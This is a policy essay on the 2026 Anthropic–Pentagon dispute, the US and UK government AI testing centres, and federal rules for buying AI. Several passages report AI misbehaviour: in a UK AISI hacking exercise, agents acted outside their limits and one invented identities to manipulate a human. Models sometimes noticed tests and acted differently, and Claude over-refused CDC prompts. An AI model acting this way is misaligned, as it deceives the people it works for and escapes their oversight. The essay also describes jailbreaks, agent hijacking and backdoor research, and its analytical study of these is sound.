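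Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The older law, from 2010, defines that risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system. The department's first instructions for applying it listed the threats as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

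### The department's argument

The department's main argument is that Congress and the president should make the rules for war and surveillance because they answer to voters. If each supplier could write its own limits into military contracts, the rules would vary by software, and voters could not change them. Officials wanted the law alone to set the limits. They said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons without human involvement.

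Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's answer. Thayer (2026) made the same point about operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* after the department lost in California. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, and filed a brief on the department's side.

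In court, the department came to argue mostly that it could not trust Anthropic. Its reasoning was that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a supplier with strong moral views might train a future version to hold back in ways that tests would miss. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

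The point about democratic authority is a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to punish a company that declines to sell for some purpose. The government can still buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The word "lawful" also restricts the department less than it seems to, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, is a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite.

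### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued for the weapons limit on the grounds of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military expertise.

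Anthropic justified the surveillance limit by pointing to a gap in the law. American agencies can buy some commercial records about people, such as location data, without a warrant. The staff time needed to use these records once gave people some protection, but a model can combine millions of them into profiles. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for that. It also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

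Amodei added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would erode its founding purpose.

The two limits should be judged separately. Whether Claude can reliably run a weapon is a factual question. Anthropic knows more about this than most customers do, and the department could prove it wrong by testing. The objection to mass surveillance would still apply to a perfectly reliable model, so it is a view about what the law should be, and critics can fairly ask why a company's view should count. One answer is that Anthropic only declined to supply the tool and did not try to stop others from doing so. That answer would be much weaker if every company able to build the tool also refused, because together they would have the veto that Hegseth feared.

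### Two courts, two answers

Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond.

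The government's conduct hurt its case. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin saw this as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

Lin did not rule on whether the limits were wise. In her March opinion, which the post *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces, she noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could stop using Claude and find another supplier.

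The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial risk to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

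On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the department. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for its decision. Axios reported that both judges in the majority had raised the concern at the May hearing that Claude is opaque. But this is true of every large model, and the department conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its rivals. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

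| Measure | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's order, February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
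| Designation under the 2018 law | Excluded Claude from the department's information systems, including those that contractors run | Appeals court upheld it |

Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon, roughly as MeriTalk, a trade news site, described its position in April. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. He cited three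 major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Limits on use and the safety of the model

A limit on use is a promise by the customer. It doesn't change the model, and it works only if the customer keeps the promise or a court enforces it. Technical safety is a property of the model and the software around it, including how the developer trained the model, how it behaves in tests and whether filters catch dangerous requests. Technical safeguards work even if the customer is dishonest, at least until someone finds a way around them.

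The Pentagon wanted to change the limits on use in Anthropic's usage policy. Its demand did not concern how Anthropic trained or tested its models. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes stop it, and the usage policy. Claude Gov kept the training and the policy, but its monitoring software only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see.

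Accepting it would therefore not have directly changed Anthropic's defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, but it could still have reduced the safety margin. A model that runs a weapon by itself must be far more reliable than one that summarises reports, so permitting wider use means the model needs to be safer without making it so.

The legal arguments touched on technical safety in two places, one of which involved refusals by Claude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or even careless. Government lawyers still cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. If refusals count against a supplier, developers have a reason to weaken the safeguards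 in their models as well as those in their contracts.

The department also feared a hidden change in a future model. It first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped this argument because the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version without Anthropic's supervision. These tests are a useful but incomplete safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to behave well until they saw a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The department's worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier.

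### What rivals accepted

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI published parts of the contract, which lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The contract also says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a term under which the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it would keep control of its own safety software and run the models only in the cloud.

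The main difference is who can change the limits. OpenAI's weapons term follows the department's policy, so it weakens if the policy does. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but the contract language supports his criticism of the weapons term. OpenAI's deal also suggests that the department objected less to safeguards inside a model than to a supplier setting its own limits.

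Other developers accepted similar terms. xAI had reportedly agreed to lawful use on classified systems before the February deadline, and Google reportedly did so in April. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's record of the case.

### The price of keeping a limit

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because contractors would stop using Claude to protect their military work. More than 100 corporate customers asked about the risk of dealing with Anthropic. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model.

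Suppose another developer expects to lose $2 billion if the government treats it as it treated Anthropic, and puts the chance of that at one in ten. Keeping the limit then has an expected cost of $200 million, as much as the entire contract that started the dispute. The developer would need to value the limit a great deal to keep it, especially if it knew that its rivals had dropped theirs. The incentive to drop the limit is strongest for a developer that trails the leaders, because doing so is a quick way to win a customer that a leader has lost.

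A designation can also drive away business that it does not legally prohibit. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers still advised contractors after the September ruling to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. The trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk.

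There is less evidence that the penalties changed what rivals do. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, both long before Hegseth's threat. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Public pressure also worked in the other direction and led to OpenAI's surveillance term.

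Anthropic has survived as well. Government lawyers pointed to its revenue growth in spring 2026, although Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. A developer keeps some bargaining power if the government wants its model. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in April. But the government had other ways to apply pressure, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

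### Other federal rules for buying AI

The Pentagon's lawful-use term is one of several rules that federal buyers now apply to AI. Most of the others require testing, security or disclosure.

| Rule | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office memorandum on using AI, April 2025 | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety | Each agency, which can also grant waivers |
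| Budget office memorandum on buying AI, April 2025 | Contract terms on government data, changing suppliers, testing and monitoring | Each agency's contracting staff |
| Budget office memorandum on "unbiased" language models, December 2025 | The supplier's use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, and a way to report bad answers | Each agency, mostly from the supplier's documents |
| FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services | Hundreds of security controls at the highest level | Independent assessors |
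| Draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), March 2026 | American AI, quick reports of security incidents, and a licence for any lawful government purpose | GSA, which could run its own tests |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | A security framework for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon | Depends on rules that the department writes |

The two April memoranda exclude national security systems, so they did not cover the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed. Where they do apply, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that fails the requirements. But no independent inspector tests the system. The agency itself decides whether it fails, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The agency must publish a list of its AI uses and a summary of its waivers, which outsiders can examine.

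The December memorandum implements a presidential order against "woke AI", so it concerns political slant more than catastrophic risk. Its disclosure terms could still help safety, because buyers who read a model's documentation know more about how it can fail. It also requires civilian agencies to collect each supplier's use policy, the kind of document whose limits the Pentagon wanted removed.

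FedRAMP has the strongest checks. An accredited outside company tests the security controls before authorisation, and monitoring continues afterwards. Claude passed at the highest level in June 2025. But FedRAMP tests how well a cloud service protects data, so a secure service running a dangerous model would pass.

GSA published its draft clause a week after the Pentagon imposed its penalties. The clause would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It went further than the Pentagon's demand, because developers apply many of their policies by training models to refuse. A model that declines to explain how to make a virus more dangerous may be following such a policy. An exception for safeguards against mass-casualty weapons would solve much of this problem.

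Congress came closer to addressing frontier risks in the defence act that became law in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to write security requirements for companies that develop, store or host AI for the department, and to put them in contracts. The requirements must cover theft, tampering and corrupted training data. The act also created a team to develop a common framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027. Both provisions depend on rules that the department writes and enforces itself.

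None of these rules requires a frontier developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to prove that its safeguards work. The Pentagon's own tests of Claude suggest a better contract term, one that permits a sensitive use once the model has passed a test both sides accept, such as making no more errors than trained soldiers on the same task. That would settle the reliability dispute with evidence, without giving the supplier a veto. It would not settle the dispute over surveillance, which is for Congress to decide.

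The Pentagon's penalties probably erode frontier safety by making limits expensive to keep. The evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic's rivals had begun to loosen their limits before the penalties and the litigation continues. Federal purchasing rules on security and disclosure probably raise safety slightly, but that evidence is also weak because agencies do most of the checking themselves.

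## Government testing centres in the United States and Britain

American agencies mostly do their own checks on the AI they buy, usually without a specialist laboratory. The United States and Britain also fund specialist centres that evaluate frontier models, sometimes before public release. The case for this spending is partly economic, because businesses adopt AI more readily when someone other than the seller has tested it. The centres give no subsidies, so their effect on frontier safety depends on what developers let them see and what developers do with the results.

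### Who they are and what they cost

The American centre belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

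When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, it also changed the institute's job. The department made the centre industry's main contact in government for AI testing and told it to look for national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation.

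UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says its remit is to study what advanced AI can do and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks. It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and the manipulation of people. It has no mandate to promote an industry, although its parent department does promote one.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
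|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Small, with recent departures | About 100 in May 2026 |
| Head | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Two directors |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements and a federal early-access framework | Voluntary agreements |
| Public reports | Halted by August 2026 | Regular, though much of the research stays private |

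The American figure comes from an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. UK AISI's technical staff can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At that top salary, CAISSI's whole allocation would pay 51 people and leave nothing for computers. The British government has committed £360 million to UK AISI. The extra £120 million reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* is 16 times CAISSI's yearly allocation.

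### Leadership, independence and publication

The US government hired a director for its testing centre, CAISI, in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there.

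Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Neither report shows that anyone has altered a finding.

UK AISI still had an interim director in May. Its current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed a public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November.

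The two centres once published together, releasing results in late 2024 from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By September 2025 the American centre's best-known public report was about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models it found to be behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre's public reports on AI systems had stopped.

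UK AISI still publishes results on named models, such as its evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and it can be slow to respond to Parliament. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

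### The bills in Congress

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would put the American centre into law, making it harder for a president to close. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

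Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, more than UK AISI's yearly budget before its latest increase, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

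Other bills the committee approved would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track AI flaws and a pilot on documenting models. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader framework that combines a permanent centre and frontier safety provisions with a ban on many state AI laws. That could be a poor trade for safety, because California already requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans, while the federal centre works by voluntary agreement. Separately, after OpenAI models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover how developers contain their models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

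### Early access and the June withdrawal

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't check what the testers look for or what happens when a model does badly.

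The government also has a much stronger tool in export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A member of the House of Lords said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to the debate record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The models returned on July 1.

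Export controls usually apply to goods such as chips and weapons parts. When they apply to a model that people use over the internet, they can force the company to shut off access for everyone, because it cannot sort its users by nationality in an hour and a half. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model.

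OpenAI then restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

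### Is this a licence?

An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concludes that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. There is a good case for that description, because OpenAI complied with a government request that was hard to refuse after the government had forced a rival's product off the market.

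However, a developer can still legally release a model without submitting it, and the June withdrawal was one short episode. The arrangement also lacks features of an ordinary licence, such as a published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal.

Some compulsion is useful for safety. Suppose two American developers are two months apart and a review takes 30 days. If only the leader submits its model, its lead shrinks to one month, so a purely voluntary scheme penalises the company that takes part. If both submit, the gap stays at two months and both models are tested. Chinese developers would not wait, but the review delays only the release, so the American companies can keep developing their next models. They can also keep using their finished ones internally, since a test before release does not prevent this.

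The secrecy wastes much of this advantage, because developers cannot build to a standard they have not seen. The government was also in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract when it withdrew the company's models, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the withdrawal was a safety decision or a punishment. Publishing the criteria would help with both problems.

### Seventeen days without the British testers

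UK AISI cannot compel developers to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill and, as events in September showed, on that of the US government. That month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader raised the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

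The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reversed its decision in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days.

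The stated reason was serious, since a model that finds software flaws gives whoever holds it a head start, and a government may reasonably want to patch its own systems first. But the request also made frontier models depend, for a time, on testing by the centre with an eighth of the other's funding and no current public reports. A foreign tester also has an advantage over a domestic one, because most of the companies it examines are not its own country's champions.

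### What testing has changed

The best-documented case is OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025. The institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so the testers could work faster than a real attacker.

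UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that make a model answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Its testers would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again, with roughly weekly meetings. The process produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and further training for its filters. One group of flaws let dangerous material pass in or out without triggering the filters.

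OpenAI does not say how many of these fixes came before each launch, because the work continued through both. VentureBeat reports that engineers had fixes in place for the outside testers' findings before ChatGPT Agent came out. UK AISI judges that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, searching for an attack that beat the whole system set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they found one.

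CAISI found two seemingly harmless security flaws in the same product, ChatGPT Agent, and combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent's instructions. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its owner on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the released version. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Customers were exposed in the meantime, so this shows a quick repair but not a prevented release.

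Both centres also attacked several versions of Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, they got past the filters with methods including coded messages and universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British government's accounts, credit UK AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities across all developers.

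These accounts come mostly from the testers and the companies, and both benefit from reporting that their cooperation succeeded. OpenAI also had other testers, and its campaigns on biological safeguards totalled more than 5,000 hours, so some of the flaws would probably have been found anyway. But the government testers' unusual access suggests that they found a few flaws others would have missed.

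### Stronger safeguards, still breakable

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best numbers. By then the institute had examined more than 30 systems and found weaknesses in every one. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological questions on the older system, while experts had to invent an attack on the newer one, which took more than seven hours and roughly 40 times the effort.

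That is a large improvement, but it comes from comparing only two systems in biology, where the report found that protection was usually stronger than in other subjects. The report also found that simple, widely known tricks still worked on some recent systems. The New York Times reported that in May 2026 the institute's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

The institute also found that more capable models resist attacks only slightly better. In data from a public hacking contest, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness, and the developer's effort on safeguards seemed to matter most. This gives little support to the hope that better models become easier to keep safe by themselves. The finding bears on the tradeoff between safety and performance, which decides whether cheap compute helps or harms, but it does not measure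 that tradeoff because nobody held the developers' effort constant.

Testing before release covers only part of the danger. UK AISI does not learn how companies train their top models, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The institute found no signs of deliberate underperformance in more than 2,700 records of past tests, but in a few cases models did notice the test and act differently.

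Testing can also cause incidents. In July 2026 UK AISI gave agents live internet access in a hacking exercise and turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks, but UK AISI later identified 19 actions outside those limits. Anthropic's agent took 17 of them and OpenAI's took two, according to The News. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it.

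OpenAI (2026) reports that the exercise began on July 25, that monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and that UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. The institute found no real-world harm and thinks one cause may have been that nobody had told the agents what they could use the internet for. A tester that removes a model's safeguards needs containment as good as the developer's, which is expensive for a centre with $10 million a year.

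### NIST's tests and a chemistry benchmark

NIST also tests AI outside CAISSI. In July 2026 it announced an AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

The agency has done this for years with face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes the results by name. In its tests, the best programs failed on 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. In 2019 it reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, which customers could not easily have discovered themselves.

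Scale AI, a private company that builds tests and training data for AI developers, released CAISSI's newest tool, DualChem, in October 2026 under a research agreement with the centre. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to make a particular substance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models generally answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent.

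The findings on refusals are more useful for safety. Models often judged the danger of a question differently from experts, and when they did recognise a possible misuse, they usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could respond by training its model to weigh risk against benefit.

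Scale keeps the questions private, so developers can't train on them. But Meta, which builds frontier models, has owned almost half of Scale since 2025. A test that helps a government judge developers should not depend on a company that one of them partly owns. The centre could reduce that problem by having outside chemists check a sample of the questions and the scoring.

### A clearinghouse for testers

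The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another way to expand testing. It objects that developers either test their own models or choose the firm that does. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers in the hope of being rehired.

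The paper argues that Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making a neutral technical regulator harder to build. It therefore proposes that Congress have private auditors do the testing under government oversight, much as accredited firms audit company accounts. Caroline Siegel Singh, a co-author, also criticises CAISI's position in the Associated Press report.

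The clearinghouse's weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A careful developer would join, but the one that most needs an inspection could stay away. The clearinghouse would also need experts to write the standards and check the auditors, so it would compete with CAISSI for the same scarce people. Still, it would create a record outside the White House, which has some value while the government's own centre publishes nothing.

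Britain is also building a market for testers. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and a separate accreditation body to certify them. That would add testing capacity, but it would also give UK AISI an industry to promote. This conflict of interest would be milder than if it promoted AI developers, since testing firms profit when more companies get tested, though they could also profit from tests that are easy to sell.

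### Do published scores feed the race?

Published capability scores show rivals how close they are, which can intensify a race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. UK AISI has published such a comparison, which found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so the comparison gives American developers a reason to hurry.

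The effect is probably small, because companies publish their own scores at every launch and private analysts compare them within days. A government score mainly makes that information more accurate. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's softer model of the race also suggests that public information is usually safer than private information. The effect is hard to isolate in practice. Face-recognition software improved enormously while NIST was ranking it, but advances in neural networks explain most of that improvement.

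A clean test result could also persuade a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. That would undo some of the safety gain, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's account of risk compensation.

Scoring safeguards encourages developers to make their systems hard to break, whereas scoring capability encourages them to move fast. The Trends Report does not name the systems that simple tricks defeated, so customers cannot avoid them and their developers face no penalty. Naming them at once would help attackers, but a centre could name each system after giving its developer a fixed time to repair the flaw, as is common with ordinary software.

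### The agency that promoted nuclear power

Some object that a centre told to help an industry will go easy on it, and they can point to a well-known precedent. In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it.

The two duties conflicted within two years. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the AEC's panel of safety advisers reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC issued a construction permit in August and refused to publish the panel's report. The reactor, called Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in 1966 when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of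 coolant. The accident did not release a dangerous amount of radioactivity.

The AEC withheld other bad news. A 1957 study estimated that the worst accident at a reactor could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s covered larger reactors and estimated worse consequences, and the AEC did not release it until 1973.

The AEC's role in promoting nuclear power also shaped its research budget. The division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety research, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor. When small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core, the AEC had to defend its cooling rules in public hearings that lasted 125 days. Some scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules. In 1973 the AEC took safety research away from Shaw's division, and in 1974 Congress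 abolished the AEC, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Even after the split, the regulator had problems. When about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island's operators. Some think the new regulator became too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Under the AEC, no accident at a commercial plant killed a member of the public. The AEC's clearest failures were hiding reports and neglecting research, and it is hard to say how much danger they added.

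CAISI has no licensing power, so it cannot approve a dangerous model as the AEC could approve a risky reactor. But it could fail as the AEC also did, by staying silent, and its halt in publishing is the closest parallel, whatever the reason. The government's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that a centre close to the White House might be lenient with favoured companies and harsh with others, a danger the nuclear case does not show.

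In 1957, long before it broke up the AEC, Congress partly remedied the problem by giving the panel of safety advisers its own legal status and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. A similar rule for CAISI, with an exception for details that would help attackers, would cost almost nothing. A bigger budget alone would not make the centre publish. The same rule could help in Britain, where UK AISI's parent department also backs British AI companies and the government has promised to invest £500 million in them.

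Government testing probably raises frontier safety, because developers have fixed weaknesses that the testers found. There is moderate evidence that the fixes happened but only weak evidence of how much they improved safety, since most of the evidence comes from the developers and testers themselves.

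## The White House Accord and company-paid audits

Government testers can examine a frontier model only with permission from its developer and, lately, the White House. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to arrange more of the checking themselves. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. The Accord helps American developers compete mainly by postponing binding regulation. Its effect on safety depends on how good the audits are and on whether the signers slow down.

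### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president (Deutscher, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

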